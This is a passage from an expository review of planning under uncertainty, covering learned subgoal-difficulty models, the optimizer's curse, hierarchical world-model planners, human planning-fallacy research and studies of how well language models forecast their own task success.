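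A planner can also discover which constraints matter while it plans. Chen and colleagues' model starts with almost no obstacles, simulates moving along a route, and adds an obstacle only when it is about to get in the way. It never has to compare simplifications with the full problem. In the two experiments with hidden obstacles, its predictions had correlations of 0.88 and 0.95 with how often people uncovered each obstacle, compared with 0.65 and 0.74 for Ho and colleagues' model. On the memory test, the two models did about equally well (0.95 and 0.93). Zhi-Xuan and colleagues describe planning programs that similarly restore detail where a coarse version of the problem has given a wrong answer.

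These methods work when the planner can discover its mistakes early and with little effort. In Chen and colleagues' tasks, only nearby objects matter and the whole scene stays in view, so looking ahead takes little effort. The traveller can likewise look up fares in October for the week before Christmas, which takes a minute and may show that seats are already selling out. But the objection still applies when a planner has no experience of a field and no easy way to test its guesses. It may then not learn that a constraint was tight until it is too late to change the rest of the plan.

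## Learning from experience how hard a subgoal is

If a traveller has left home at the same time before 40 flights and reached the airport in time for 36 of them, he can estimate his chance of doing so again at about 90%. He doesn't have to prove that a route exists or solve an easier version of the problem.

A *difficulty model* is anything learned from experience that estimates the chance or cost of reaching a subgoal from a given situation. In its most explicit form, it estimates

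D(s, g, k) = P(the agent reaches g within k steps | it starts in s and tries to reach g)

Here s is the agent's current state, including its money and other resources, g is the subgoal, and k is the number of steps the agent can take before the deadline. This puts the working definition of achievability in a form that a program can learn.

The probability of achieving a subgoal depends on the agent's skill, so a difficulty model trained on early attempts may underestimate what the agent can do later. The model can also overestimate it, and unlike the bounds in angelic planning, its estimates are not guaranteed to err in a known direction.

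### Training on the agent's own attempts

Each attempt provides one training example. It consists of the starting state, the subgoal, the time allowed and the outcome y, which is 1 if the agent got there and 0 if it didn't. A training program then adjusts the model to reduce its total *cross-entropy loss*, which for one attempt is

−[y log D + (1 − y) log(1 − D)]

Logarithmic loss penalises confident mistakes most. If an attempt fails, the loss is 0.9 for an estimated success probability of 0.6 and 4.6 for an estimate of 0.99 (using natural logarithms).

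The loss also pushes estimates towards the fraction of attempts that succeed. Suppose the model gives the same estimate q for n similar attempts, of which m succeeded. The total loss is −m log q − (n − m) log(1 − q), which is smallest when m/q = (n − m)/(1 − q), or q = m/n. For the traveller's 36 successes in 40 trips, q is 0.9. A neural network can also apply what it learns from one attempt to similar situations, which matters because an agent rarely starts from exactly the same state twice.

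Recordings of past behaviour are an easy source of examples of success. If an agent was in one state and five steps later in another, it could get from the first to the second in five steps, even if it was pursuing a different goal at the time. But such recordings contain no examples of failure, and a model trained only on successes could score perfectly by always predicting success. The clearest examples of failure come from real attempts to reach a subgoal.

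If an agent already has skills, such as opening a drawer or grasping a cup, a planner can use two classifiers for each skill. One estimates whether the skill would work from a given state, and the other identifies the states in which the skill normally ends. Grasping a cup by the rim or by the handle ends with the robot holding the cup, but perhaps only a grip on the rim leaves the handle free to go over a hook. Bacchus and Yang's test searched for a short plan connecting neighbouring actions. The classifiers replace that search with an estimate based on earlier attempts.

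Another kind of difficulty model is a *goal-conditioned value function*, V(s, g), which measures how good it is to be in state s when the goal is g. In one common version, the agent receives a reward of γᵀ if it reaches the goal in T steps, where γ is slightly below 1, and zero if it never does. The value is the average of this reward over attempts. It equals the probability of reaching the goal when each step has a 1 − γ chance of cutting the attempt short, so V is like D with a random deadline.

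A single score of this kind mixes distance with risk, so a planner that uses only the score can't tell a long, safe route from a short, risky one. With γ = 0.9, for example, a goal that the agent is certain to reach in seven steps has a value of 0.48, while a goal that it reaches in one step half the time, and otherwise never, has a value of 0.45.

A planner choosing a subgoal needs to know how likely it is to reach the subgoal and how much closer that would bring it to the final goal. A subgoal one step away is easy to reach but achieves little. Some planners therefore generate candidates that look like progress and discard those they are unlikely to reach. *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning* (Barbeau, Roy and colleagues, 2026) mentions a recent system by Haramati and colleagues that uses a separately trained value function for this.

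### A robot that learned which towers would stand

In *Active Learning of Abstract Plan Feasibility*, Noseworthy, Moses and colleagues (2021) had a robot arm learn to predict whether it could build a tower of blocks. An abstract plan says which block goes where in the tower, but not how the arm should grasp or move it. The plan counts as feasible only if a lower-level planner can find the movements and the tower stands when the robot builds it. Some blocks contain a hidden lead ball, so their weight is off-centre.

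A tower can't stand if its lower part has already fallen over. The model therefore estimates the chance that each placement will hold, given that the earlier ones did, and multiplies:

P(the tower stands) = P(block 2 holds) × P(block 3 holds | block 2 held) × …

The formula starts with the second block because the researchers assumed that the robot could always place the first one on the table. If the chances for the other three blocks are 0.95, 0.9 and 0.8, for example, a four-block tower has a 68% chance of standing. This approach also provides a training example after every block instead of one per tower.

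The robot needed 55 hours to build 400 towers, or about eight minutes each, so it had to choose them carefully. It used ten neural networks to predict whether a tower would stand, and looked for towers on which their predictions were confident but conflicting. Suppose five networks give a tower a 95% chance of standing and the other five give it 5%. The average is 50%, and building the tower will show that half of the networks are badly wrong. If all ten give a tower a 50% chance, the average is the same, but the result will not favour any network over another. The standard measure of how much the robot can expect to learn from a tower is the uncertainty of the average prediction minus the average uncertainty of the individual predictions. This is 0.71 bits for the first tower and zero for the second.

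After training, the robot received five blocks at a time from a set it had never handled. A planner sampled many possible towers and picked the one with the highest expected score, meaning its score if it stood multiplied by its estimated chance of standing. Noseworthy and colleagues compared the learned model with a physics calculation that assumed perfect placement and with a simulation that added random errors of a few millimetres. These are the numbers of towers that stood:

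| Task | Perfect-placement calculation | Simulation with errors | Learned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tallest tower | 7 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Longest overhang | 2 of 10 | 8 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Largest unsupported area | 2 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 9 of 10 |
| Total | 11 of 30 | 24 of 30 | 27 of 30 |

The difference between 27 and 24 is too small to show that learning beats a simulation with errors, and the simulation's towers scored better on unsupported area. Both methods did far better than the calculation that assumed perfect placement. A tower with the longest possible overhang is close to tipping over, so a small misplacement brings it down. A robot that learns from its own towers takes such errors into account without anyone having to describe them.

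### Proposing subgoals and testing them

Czechowski, Odrzygóźdź and colleagues (2021), in *Subgoal Search For Complex Reasoning Tasks*, trained a neural network to suggest subgoals and then tested each suggestion by trying to reach it. They used three kinds of problem: Rubik's Cube; Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets; and proofs of mathematical inequalities. The program works as follows:

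1. A generator takes the current state and suggests several states that might come k steps later in a solution.
2. A low-level policy tries to reach each suggestion within a few steps. If it fails, the program discards the suggestion.
3. A value function estimates how far each remaining subgoal is from the solution.
4. The program continues from the most promising one.

The generator learned from recorded solutions, which didn't have to be good. For Rubik's Cube, the researchers made 30 random turns from the solved position and reversed the sequence to get a solution.

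The program did much better than a similar search that chose one action at a time, with the same limit on how many states each could examine. It solved nearly every cube, while the other search solved fewer than 10%. With a limit of 100 states, it succeeded on 91% of 15-step proofs, compared with 24% for the other search. On the largest Sokoban boards, with a limit of 5,000 states, it solved 77% and the other search solved 58%.

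Many of the suggestions were bad. On small Sokoban boards, slightly more than 65% of them brought the puzzle closer to a solution, but 17% took it further away and another 5% led to positions with no solution at all. For the cube and the proofs, the low-level policy could reach only about half of the suggestions. Some of the rest may have been within reach of a better policy, so the test measures only what this agent can reach. The program still succeeds because it can simulate these puzzles perfectly, and a failed test wastes only computing time.

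More distant subgoals (a larger k) shorten the search, but the generator makes more mistakes and the low-level policy fails more often. The best distance was three steps for the proofs and four for the cube.

In *Fast and Precise*, Zawalski, Tyrolski and colleagues (2022) presented a successor that uses several distances, trying the longest first and falling back on shorter ones when it gets stuck. They also added a *verifier*, a difficulty model that estimates whether the low-level policy can reach a subgoal. To train it, they ran the program without a verifier and recorded which subgoals the policy reached. The finished program accepts a subgoal if the verifier's score is high, rejects it if the score is low, and otherwise runs the low-level policy to find out.

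On 15-step proofs with a limit of 50 states, the new program succeeded 59% of the time, compared with 4% for the best version with a single fixed distance. The program still succeeded 51.5% of the time without the verifier, so the verifier accounted for only a small part of the improvement. With a limit of 1,000 states, the verifier made almost no difference (95.7% and 95.5%).

Zawalski and colleagues also tried having the generator decide how far ahead to look, but this worked no better than a fixed distance. They speculate that the difficulty of a state is hard to learn and easier to discover by searching. This is a reason not to rely on difficulty models when attempts take almost no effort. It is a weaker reason for a traveller, who can't try a dozen ways of reaching the airport and keep the one that worked.

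### Planning with learned world models

A robot that works from camera images has no set of rules for testing its subgoals. It can instead learn a *world model*, a program that predicts the result of a given action. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026), from researchers at Meta and three other institutions, tested such a model on a robot arm that was given a picture of the finished scene and had to pick up a cup or a box and put it down elsewhere. The underlying world model was trained on about 130 hours of recordings of robots handling objects.

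A flat planner looks for actions whose predicted result most resembles the picture of the goal. This works for reaching towards something. But to move a cup, the arm may first have to go where the cup is now, which can make the scene look less like the goal. The flat planner never completed the task.

The hierarchical planner, HWM, adds a second world model that predicts up to four seconds ahead. This model uses *macro-actions* instead of individual movements. Each macro-action is a short list of numbers that summarises a stretch of movement. The high-level planner searches for macro-actions that lead to the goal. The first state the model predicts along the way becomes the subgoal for the low-level planner, and both levels replan as new images arrive.

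| Planner | Subgoal | Cup | Box |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat | None | 0% | 0% |
| Flat | Made by hand | 80% | 80% |
| Hierarchical | Its own | 70% | 60% |
| Hierarchical | Made by hand | 80% | 80% |

The hand-made subgoal was a picture of the arm at the point where it should grasp the object. With it, the flat planner succeeded 80% of the time, so its world model must have been good enough for the task, and the planner had lacked an intermediate target. HWM found most of the missing targets by itself. But each figure comes from 50 trials, so a rate of 70% is uncertain by about 13 percentage points either way. Subgoals also help little if the agent can't reach them. Octo, a robot-control program that doesn't plan with a world model, succeeded only 20% and 10% of the time with the same pictures.

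HWM does not explicitly estimate the chance of reaching a subgoal. Its high-level model learned from changes that occurred in recordings, so the states it predicts tend to be reachable. But when the researchers used more than four numbers per macro-action, the planner tended to propose subgoals that made sense as part of a route but that the low-level planner had trouble reaching.

Planning at two levels helped more when the goal was farther away on Push-T, a simulated task in which the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position. When the goal was 25 steps away, the flat planner succeeded 84% of the time and the hierarchical one 89%. At 75 steps, the success rates were 17% and 61%. The success rate of HIQL, a hierarchical method that uses goal-conditioned value functions, fell from 55% to 20%.

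### A good ending with a useless middle

Adding a second level doesn't always help. In *Mind the Gap*, Caselli, Massafra and colleagues (2026) added one to a smaller world model, LeWorldModel, left the original low-level planner unchanged, and called the result Hi-LeWM. On Push-T with goals 50 steps away, the flat planner succeeded 52.7% of the time and Hi-LeWM 38.7%.

To find out which level was causing the failures, Caselli and colleagues replaced Hi-LeWM's subgoals with states from recordings in which the block had reached the goal. Success rose to 73.3%. The low-level planner could evidently reach good subgoals, but the high-level planner wasn't providing them.

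They then examined the high-level model's predictions for two successive stages and measured how far these were from the recorded states (as a mean squared error):

| Source of the macro-actions | Error at the first stage | Error at the second stage |
|---|---|---|
| Recordings | 0.081 | 0.216 |
| The planner's search | 0.347 | 0.011 |

The planner had found macro-actions that appeared to end almost exactly at the goal, but their first stage was far from anything in the recording. It had compared macro-actions only by where they ended, whereas the low-level planner acts on the first stage. Distance from the recording doesn't prove that a subgoal is bad, since the block might reach the goal by another route. But the subgoals also looked blurred when the researchers turned them back into images, and the jump to 73.3% with recorded subgoals also suggests that the planner's own subgoals were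 bad.

A traveller can make a similar mistake with a misprinted timetable. If it lists a train as covering 300 kilometres in ten minutes, itineraries that use that train will appear to arrive earlier than they would. If he compares a hundred itineraries and picks the one that arrives earliest, he is therefore quite likely to pick one that relies on the misprint.

### Why the best-looking option disappoints

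Choosing the highest estimate favours overestimates even when the estimates are right on average. Suppose a planner considers 100 subgoals, each with a true chance of 0.5. Its estimates have random errors that average zero and follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1. The probability that all 100 estimates are below 0.5 + 0.1z is

Φ(z)¹⁰⁰

where Φ(z) is the probability that one standard normal variable is below z. For z = 2.5, Φ(z) is 0.9938, and its hundredth power is about 0.54. So there is almost an even chance that at least one subgoal will look better than 0.75, and the highest estimate will average about 0.75. The planner will choose that subgoal, expect to succeed three times in four, and succeed half the time.

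Decision analysts call this the *optimizer's curse*. It grows slowly with the number of options. The highest estimate among ten such subgoals would be about 0.65, and among a thousand about 0.82. It also grows in proportion to the errors, so with 100 subgoals and errors half as large, the highest estimate would be about 0.63.

Czechowski and colleagues measured a similar effect in Sokoban. They looked at groups of nearby positions equally far from a solution. The value function's estimates within a group had a standard deviation of 2.43, while moving one step closer to the solution raised the estimate by only 1.34 on average. As a result, there was a 64% chance that the value function rated some position in the group higher than every position one step closer to the solution.

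The other main weakness of difficulty models is that they become less accurate away from their training data. Zawalski and colleagues trained their program on 15-step proofs and tested it on proofs of up to 28 steps. Its success rate fell by about 3.5% on average for each extra step, although it kept more than half of its original performance. The earlier fixed-distance program had lost half of its by 21 steps. These figures are for whole programs, so they don't show how much of the decline came from wrong estimates of difficulty.

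The two weaknesses make each other worse. Suppose that 90 of the 100 subgoals are familiar, with errors of 0.05, and ten are unfamiliar, with errors of 0.2. All have a true chance of 0.5. The best of the familiar ones will look like about 0.62 and the best of the unfamiliar ones like about 0.81, so the planner will usually choose one of the ten unfamiliar subgoals, even though they are no better than the rest. Caselli and colleagues give essentially this explanation for Hi-LeWM's failure. Its planner could try macro-actions unlike any in the training data, and its model's wrong predictions made some of them look better than they were.

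### Remedies and how well they work

A planner can correct a high estimate by moving it back towards the average. If the true chances have mean m and variance v, and the errors have variance e, the corrected estimate is

m + (estimate − m) × v/(v + e)

In the example with 100 equally good subgoals, v is zero, so the correction changes every estimate to 0.5. If the true chances instead vary as much as the errors do, with a standard deviation of 0.1, the highest estimate will be about 0.85, and the correction reduces it to about 0.68. Choosing that subgoal is still much better than choosing one at random. But to apply the correction, an agent must know roughly how large its errors are, and it can measure them only in situations like those it has already tried.

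It also helps to check the chosen subgoal with an estimate that wasn't used to choose it. If the new estimate's errors are independent, it will average 0.5 in the original example and reveal the mistake. Models trained on the same data often make the same mistakes, so a second network may miss some of the first one's errors. Attempting the subgoal is a better check, and the low-level policy in Subgoal Search does this in simulation.

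Subgoals that are further apart are easier to distinguish. When Czechowski and colleagues compared a group of equally distant Sokoban positions with positions four steps closer to the solution, the chance that one of the group looked better fell from 64% to 29%. They also tested the idea on an artificial grid where they could control the errors. With large errors, a search that moved one step at a time reached the goal in 14% of cases, while one with subgoals up to four steps away always reached it. The grid test somewhat overstates the method's advantage, because one of the suggested subgoals was always the best available.

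Another remedy is to keep the search close to what the model has seen. HWM's high-level planner cuts off the most extreme 2% of training values at each end of every number in a macro-action. Caselli and colleagues restricted Hi-LeWM more tightly, allowing it to try only small variations on sequences of macro-actions from the recordings. They tested this both with regular replanning and with a plan in which the high level set all its subgoals at the start:

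| Planner | Goal 50 steps away | Goal 75 steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Flat | 52.7% | 18.0% |
| Hi-LeWM, free search | 38.7% | 15.3% |
| Hi-LeWM, restricted, replans | 48.7% | 32.7% |
| Hi-LeWM, restricted, subgoals fixed at the start | 64.0% | 22.0% |

Restricting the search helped in every case, but neither version was best at both distances. At 50 steps, the better version was still below the 73.3% reached with recorded subgoals. The researchers tried many settings and the table reports the best results, so the optimizer's curse applies here too, and the figures are probably somewhat too high.

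Xiang and Liu (2026), in *Learning Goal-Conditioned Subgoals through Frozen Hierarchical World Models*, replaced the high-level search with a small network trained to guide HWM's high-level model directly to the next subgoal. The training penalised departures from the recorded intermediate states as well as from the final one, so a good final state could not make up for poor intermediate ones. The success rate rose by 19 to 36 percentage points on three simulated benchmarks and stayed level on a fourth. This fits the view that free search does harm, but the new network also had extra training on how recorded trajectories reach their goals, which may explain part of the gain.

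A planner can also reward intermediate progress while it searches. Barbeau and colleagues' system predicts a series of subgoals from a written instruction and favours actions that pass close to each of them, giving more weight to the earlier ones. It predicts the subgoals again at every step, so a bad prediction need not affect it for long. It outperformed both flat and hierarchical planners that worked from a picture of the goal.

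Staying close to past experience can rule out a good solution that nobody has recorded. To widen its experience, an agent has to make attempts whose outcome it can't predict well. During training, disagreement between models can help it find such attempts, and Noseworthy and colleagues used it to choose which towers to build. When the agent has to rely on the result, the same disagreement is a warning sign. Their robot could let towers fall over during 55 hours of training, but a traveller applying for his first visa, with a flight already booked, can't practise in a comparable way.

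## How well people and language models predict their own success

Few planners have a difficulty model trained on thousands of attempts. A traveller who wonders whether he can get a visa in three weeks, for example, has to rely on his own sense of how hard it will be. Psychologists have compared such judgements with the actual outcomes. Researchers have since done the same with language models, which are programs that produce text and can also carry out tasks with software tools.

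### Calibration and ranking

*Calibration* is how closely an agent's stated probabilities match how often the predicted events happen. If a calibrated agent gives each of 50 subgoals an 80% chance, it achieves about 40 of them. *Ranking* is an agent's ability to give higher probabilities to the subgoals it will achieve than to those it won't.

An agent can be well calibrated without being able to rank tasks by how likely it is to succeed, and it can rank them well without being calibrated. Suppose Anna and Ben each try ten tasks and succeed at five. Anna gives every task a 50% chance. Ben gives 90% to the five he will finish and 80% to the five he won't. Anna is perfectly calibrated, but she can't use her forecasts to choose which task to try first. Ben ranks the tasks perfectly, but his forecasts average 85%, so he is overconfident by 35 percentage points.

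The usual measure of ranking, AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen success had a higher forecast than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. Anna scores 0.5, which is chance level, and Ben scores 1. The *Brier score* is the average squared difference between the forecast pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure:

(1/N) × Σ(pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Anna scores 0.25 and Ben 0.325 on this measure, where zero is perfect, so Ben does worse. But his mistake is easier to correct, because he only has to learn that his "80%" means failure. A planner choosing between two routes to a subgoal mainly needs to rank them correctly, while one deciding whether to buy a non-refundable ticket needs calibrated probabilities.

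### Feelings of getting closer

Janet Metcalfe and David Wiebe (1987), in *Intuition in Insight and Noninsight Problem Solving*, compared routine algebra with "insight" problems, which people usually solve by seeing them in a new way. In a typical insight problem, water lilies on a lake double in area every day and cover it on day 60, and the solver has to say when they covered half of it (day 59). Participants first judged how likely they were to solve each problem. While working, they repeatedly rated how "warm", or close to the solution, they felt.

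The judgements made beforehand predicted success on the algebra problems but not on the insight problems. Warmth rose gradually during algebra but tended to stay low on insight problems until just before the answer. In an earlier study, Metcalfe had found that a steady rise in warmth on insight problems more often preceded a wrong answer. Participants also expected to do better than they did, especially on insight problems, where other people's success rate predicted their results better than their own judgement did.

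A feeling of progress is therefore more useful for some gaps in a plan than for others. It is probably reliable for someone filling in a long but familiar tax form, but someone whose plan needs a new idea can't tell from the feeling whether the idea is about to come.

### Quick judgements of solvability

Before trying a problem, people also form an impression of whether it can be solved at all. Tirza Lauterman and Rakefet Ackerman (2019) tested this with Raven's matrices, which are grids of patterns with one piece missing. They made unsolvable versions by swapping elements, which broke the pattern's rule but kept its parts. Participants had four seconds to judge whether each matrix had a solution, and then worked on it for as long as they liked.

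Participants were more likely to call a matrix solvable if it came from an easy original, although the original's difficulty did not affect whether the version they saw had a solution. Their first impression also predicted how long they spent on the matrix and how confident they were at the end, so a misleading cue can affect how much effort a person puts in.

Ackerman and Beller (2017) gave people sets of three words that may or may not share a fourth word, as "pine", "crab" and "sauce" share "apple". People tended to judge a set solvable if the words brought many associations to mind, but the number of associations was a poor guide to whether a shared word existed. Topolinski and colleagues (2016) found that people think anagrams are more solvable when the jumbled letters are easy to pronounce, though pronounceable anagrams tend to be harder. In both studies, people were misled by something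 that made the problem easy to take in. Similarly, a visa application with a short, clear form may look easy even if the embassy has no appointments for two months.

### The planning fallacy

Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994), in *Exploring the "Planning Fallacy"*, asked 37 psychology students when they would finish their honours theses. These are the averages:

| | Days |
|---|---|
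| Prediction if everything went as well as possible | 27.4 |
| Realistic prediction | 33.9 |
| Prediction if everything went as badly as possible | 48.6 |
| Actual time | 55.5 |

In one study, only about 30% of students finished their theses by the date they had called realistic, and the average thesis took longer than the average worst-case prediction. This is an example of the *planning fallacy*, people's tendency to underestimate how long their own tasks will take, even when they know that similar tasks have overrun.

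In a 1995 follow-up, the same researchers asked students for dates by which they were 50%, 75% and 99% sure of finishing an academic project. 13% of the students finished by their 50% date, 19% by their 75% date and 45% by their 99% date.

When students thought aloud while predicting when they would finish a task, they talked mostly about how they would do it and seldom about how earlier tasks had gone. Their optimism disappeared when they had to recall earlier tasks and describe how that experience applied to the current one, but not when they only had to recall them. People who predicted when someone else would finish tended to overestimate how long the task would take.

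These experiments measure how long students took rather than whether they succeeded, and most of them did finish. But when a task has a deadline, finishing late counts as failure. A student who is "99% sure" of finishing by the day before a flight, and is as badly calibrated as the students in the follow-up, will more often than not still be working when the flight leaves.

### Whether listing the steps helps

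If people are too optimistic because their plans have gaps, filling in the gaps should improve their estimates. Justin Kruger and Matt Evans (2004) tested this in *If You Don't Want to Be Late, Enumerate*. They asked some participants to list the parts of a task before estimating how long it would take. The tasks included holiday shopping, getting ready for a date, formatting a document and preparing food. Listing the parts lengthened the estimates and reduced the bias, especially for tasks with many parts. Darryl Forsyth and Christopher Burt (2008) found that people also allowed more total time for office work when they estimated each part separately than when they estimated the whole.

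Other experiments found no benefit, or found that predictions got worse. Stephanie Byram (1997) asked people how long they would take to assemble a computer stand, and breaking the job into steps did not make their predictions less optimistic. Buehler and Griffin (2003) had people plan in detail when, where and how they would do their Christmas shopping or an assignment. This made their predictions more optimistic, but they did not finish correspondingly earlier.

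One likely reason for the difference is that "listing the steps" can mean two things. Someone who lists everything a task involves may notice something he had forgotten, such as wrapping the presents, whereas working out a detailed schedule means imagining one way for the task to go well, and the details make that way seem more likely. Jessica Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) found that people predicted later finishing times when they planned backwards from the goal. Planning backwards may make people notice steps and obstacles they would otherwise have missed.

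Even the positive results don't show that people learn much about a particular task by listing its parts. If someone always rounds small durations up, adding ten of them will give a longer total than a single estimate of the whole task. When the single estimate was too short, the longer one will usually be closer to the truth, but so would the single estimate plus 30%. To show that listing steps is informative, an experiment would have to find that it helps people tell which tasks will overrun. Comparing average estimates with average times can't test this.

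### The outside view

Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky (1979) proposed setting the plan aside and asking how similar projects turned out. Kahneman later called this the *outside view*, in contrast to the inside view, which a planner gets from thinking about the steps. His example is a team writing a school textbook and curriculum, whose members expected to finish in 18 to 30 months. Kahneman asked a curriculum expert on the team about comparable groups. The expert recalled that about 40% had never finished and that the rest had taken seven to ten years, but he had not used this knowledge in his own estimate. The team finished eight years later.

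*Reference-class forecasting* turns the outside view into a procedure:

1. Choose a class of similar past projects.
2. Collect their outcomes, such as how far each went over budget.
3. Find where the new project belongs in that distribution, and adjust its estimate accordingly.

Bent Flyvbjerg and colleagues (2002) found that nearly nine out of ten of 258 transport projects went over budget, and that rail projects cost 45% more than forecast on average. Guidance written for the British government in 2004 therefore recommended adding 40% to the estimated cost of a rail project for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance. Adding 57% to the £255 million base cost of a planned tram line in Edinburgh gives about £400 million, compared with the promoters' estimate of £320 million. Even the corrected forecast may have been too low, since the network that eventually opened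 cost £776 million, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the route had changed.

In a better test, Jordy Batselier and Mario Vanhoucke (2016) applied several forecasting methods to real projects with known outcomes. Reference-class forecasting predicted both cost and time most accurately.

The standard objection is that every project belongs to many classes, and the method doesn't determine which one to use. The traveller who reached the airport on time for 36 of 40 flights has a 90% record. But suppose only five of the 40 flights left before 7 a.m., and he was on time for three of them. His record for a 6 a.m. flight is then either 90% or 60%, depending on the class. The narrower class is more like the new case, but five trips are too few to distinguish a true rate of 60% from one of 85%. A person who wants a particular answer can also look for the class that gives it.

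Choosing a reference class is a serious problem for unprecedented projects, where people can disagree about the right class indefinitely. It matters less for repeated projects. If a student handed in his essays the night before the deadline in every plausible class, he doesn't have to decide which class is correct. When the classes give different estimates, the differences at least show how uncertain his prediction should be.

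### A puzzle with no trial moves

Raymond Arnold, who runs workshops on planning, devised an exercise that tests people's confidence in a plan with unknown parts. It uses *Baba Is You*, a puzzle game in which players can change the rules by pushing words around. Players normally learn how a level works by experimenting, but Arnold asked them to write a complete plan before making a move and to give each step a probability.

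He first ran the exercise with three junior AI alignment researchers, one at a time. Each looked at a level, concluded that it was impossible unless some doubtful assumption was true, gave that assumption a probability of about 70%, then tried the plan and failed. Each did this three times, and all nine assumptions were wrong. One researcher eventually lowered his estimate to 60%. If the assumptions had been independent and each had a 70% chance of being true, the probability of all nine being wrong would have been 0.3⁹, or about two in 100,000.

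The players had some reason for thinking this way. The designer of a puzzle guarantees that it has a solution, so an assumption must be true if the level can't be solved without it. But the players wrongly thought they had ruled out everything else. Suppose a player has thought of one way he might have misunderstood the rules, and there are four others, just as likely, that he hasn't thought of. His assumption then has a 20% chance of being right. One experienced player estimated that when he was stuck like this, fewer than a tenth of his guesses worked. The reasoning is even weaker outside a puzzle, because there may be no solution.

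The evidence is anecdotal. Three people made all nine predictions, there was no control group, and the levels were meant to be counterintuitive. Arnold's partner reported similar results from a second group, including one person who was 90% sure of a plan that failed. A later group, which included some more experienced people, did better. One person planned the level correctly at the first attempt, and another failed but had given the plan a suitably low probability of success. A third gave each of three attempts about a 50% chance and was surprised by where the errors came from, although he had expected to be surprised. Arnold doesn't give the size of either of these later groups.

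The exercise clearly shows one way a gap in a plan can produce overconfidence. The players judged an assumption more likely because their plan needed it to be true. Whether such optimism can ever be useful is a separate question from whether it is accurate.

### Language models' forecasts before they start

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, asked models from the Llama, GPT and Claude families to estimate their chance of solving each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks, and separately had them attempt the tasks. They turned off the models' hidden reasoning, since a model could otherwise have solved a task before giving its estimate. Every model was overconfident, but most did better than chance at ranking the tasks by how likely they were to solve them. More capable models were not generally less overconfident or better at ranking,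 although newer Claude models tended to improve on both.

Later models have shown the same bias on longer tasks. In *Blind Spots* (2026), models forecast their success on computer-terminal tasks from the task descriptions, before taking any action. On two sets of tasks, GLM-5.2 overestimated its success rate by 13 and 15 percentage points, and the much smaller Qwen3.5-9B by 38 and 41. On the harder set, all the models lowered their forecasts, but by less than their success rates fell.

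In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues, 2026), ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra listed 100 unsolved conjectures in geometric analysis that it thought it had at least a 50% chance of settling. The researchers removed 13, mostly because they had already been solved or were faultily stated. The model gave itself an average 61.7% chance of settling each of the remaining 87, but it settled nine, or 10.3%. Its Brier score was 0.351, worse than the 0.25 it would have got by answering "50%" every time.

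Its AUROC, however, was 0.714. It settled four of the 17 conjectures it had given at least a 75% chance of success, and only five of the other 70. A mathematician could therefore have used the forecasts to decide where to start, but not to estimate how many proofs to expect. The AUROC is uncertain because there were only nine successes, some of them closely related.

Part of the overconfidence may be the optimizer's curse, because the study includes only conjectures that the model had picked as promising. But Khaitan and colleagues also report that the model repeatedly mistook a plausible reduction for a full proof. It gave its highest forecast, 90%, to a conjecture that it reduced to a set of inequalities but then could not prove those inequalities. It had an abstract plan but underestimated the work needed to complete the proof.

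Models also have difficulty recognising when a subgoal is impossible. In *OSWorld-Pro*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) had people examine recordings of AI agents using computers and mark whether the subgoal at each step was feasible. A subgoal is infeasible if, for example, it requires a menu option that doesn't exist. People marked the subgoal infeasible 15.3% of the time. GPT-5.6 Sol, judging the same recordings, did so 9.7% of the time with no reasoning and 5.1% of the time with the most reasoning. Wang and colleagues suspect that the judgement is hard because an option that looks missing may be in an unopened sub-menu.

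Agents differ greatly in how long they persist with infeasible subgoals. Claude Opus 5 spent an average of 9.5 steps on each one, and Claude Sonnet 5 spent 39.8.

### Forecasts during and after the work

Barkan and colleagues tested whether language models forecast their own success better as they work through a task and learn more about its steps. They gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 real software problems and asked for a new forecast after every action. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became substantially less overconfident. Four of the ten models were significantly better at ranking the problems by their chance of success at the end than at the start. Models that reasoned before acting did no better than the others.

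Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, separated the forecasting from the work. One copy of a model tried to fix a software problem, and another copy estimated the chance of success, either before the attempt or after seeing the proposed fix. The forecasting copy could read the code but not run it. These are the results for 100 problems:

| Model | Actual success | Average forecast after seeing the fix | AUROC before | AUROC after |
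|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

All three models ranked the problems slightly less accurately after seeing the fix. None of the differences is statistically significant, but the results show no sign that seeing the completed steps helped. One forecaster first gave a 45% chance of success because the agent might not find the exact name of a browser setting. It raised this to 82% after reading a plausible-looking fix, which then failed. Something similar happened to people who planned their Christmas shopping in detail.

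The models lost confidence when they looked at unfinished work. Claude's average forecast of success fell from 58% a quarter of the way through to 17% at three quarters. But forecasts fell by about as much on attempts that succeeded as on those that failed, so the drop was almost useless for predicting which attempts would succeed.

Asking the forecaster to look for bugs reduced overconfidence. For GPT-5.2-Codex, this lowered all forecasts by about the same amount, and a simple statistical correction of the original forecasts gave much better calibration. For the other two models, forecasts fell further on failed fixes than on successful ones, which suggests the search found real faults, but the sample was too small to be sure.

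Newer models still overestimate their success. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave models 26 engineering tasks lasting up to 18 hours, such as designing an electric aircraft. The models could test their work on some cases, and the researchers then scored it on hidden ones. On average, scores were 18 points lower on the hidden cases, and models overestimated their hidden scores by 21 points. They evidently made little allowance for conditions they had not tested.

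### Forecasts of time and effort

Language models can overestimate how long a task will take them, whereas people tend to underestimate it, a bias known as the planning fallacy. In *AgentTime*, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) asked three agents how many minutes they would need for each of 222 tasks. Each agent's median forecast was 15 minutes, but the median actual time was 13 minutes for Claude Fable 5.1, 10 for GPT-6 Astra and 6 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Depending on the agent, 63% to 83% of forecasts were too high.

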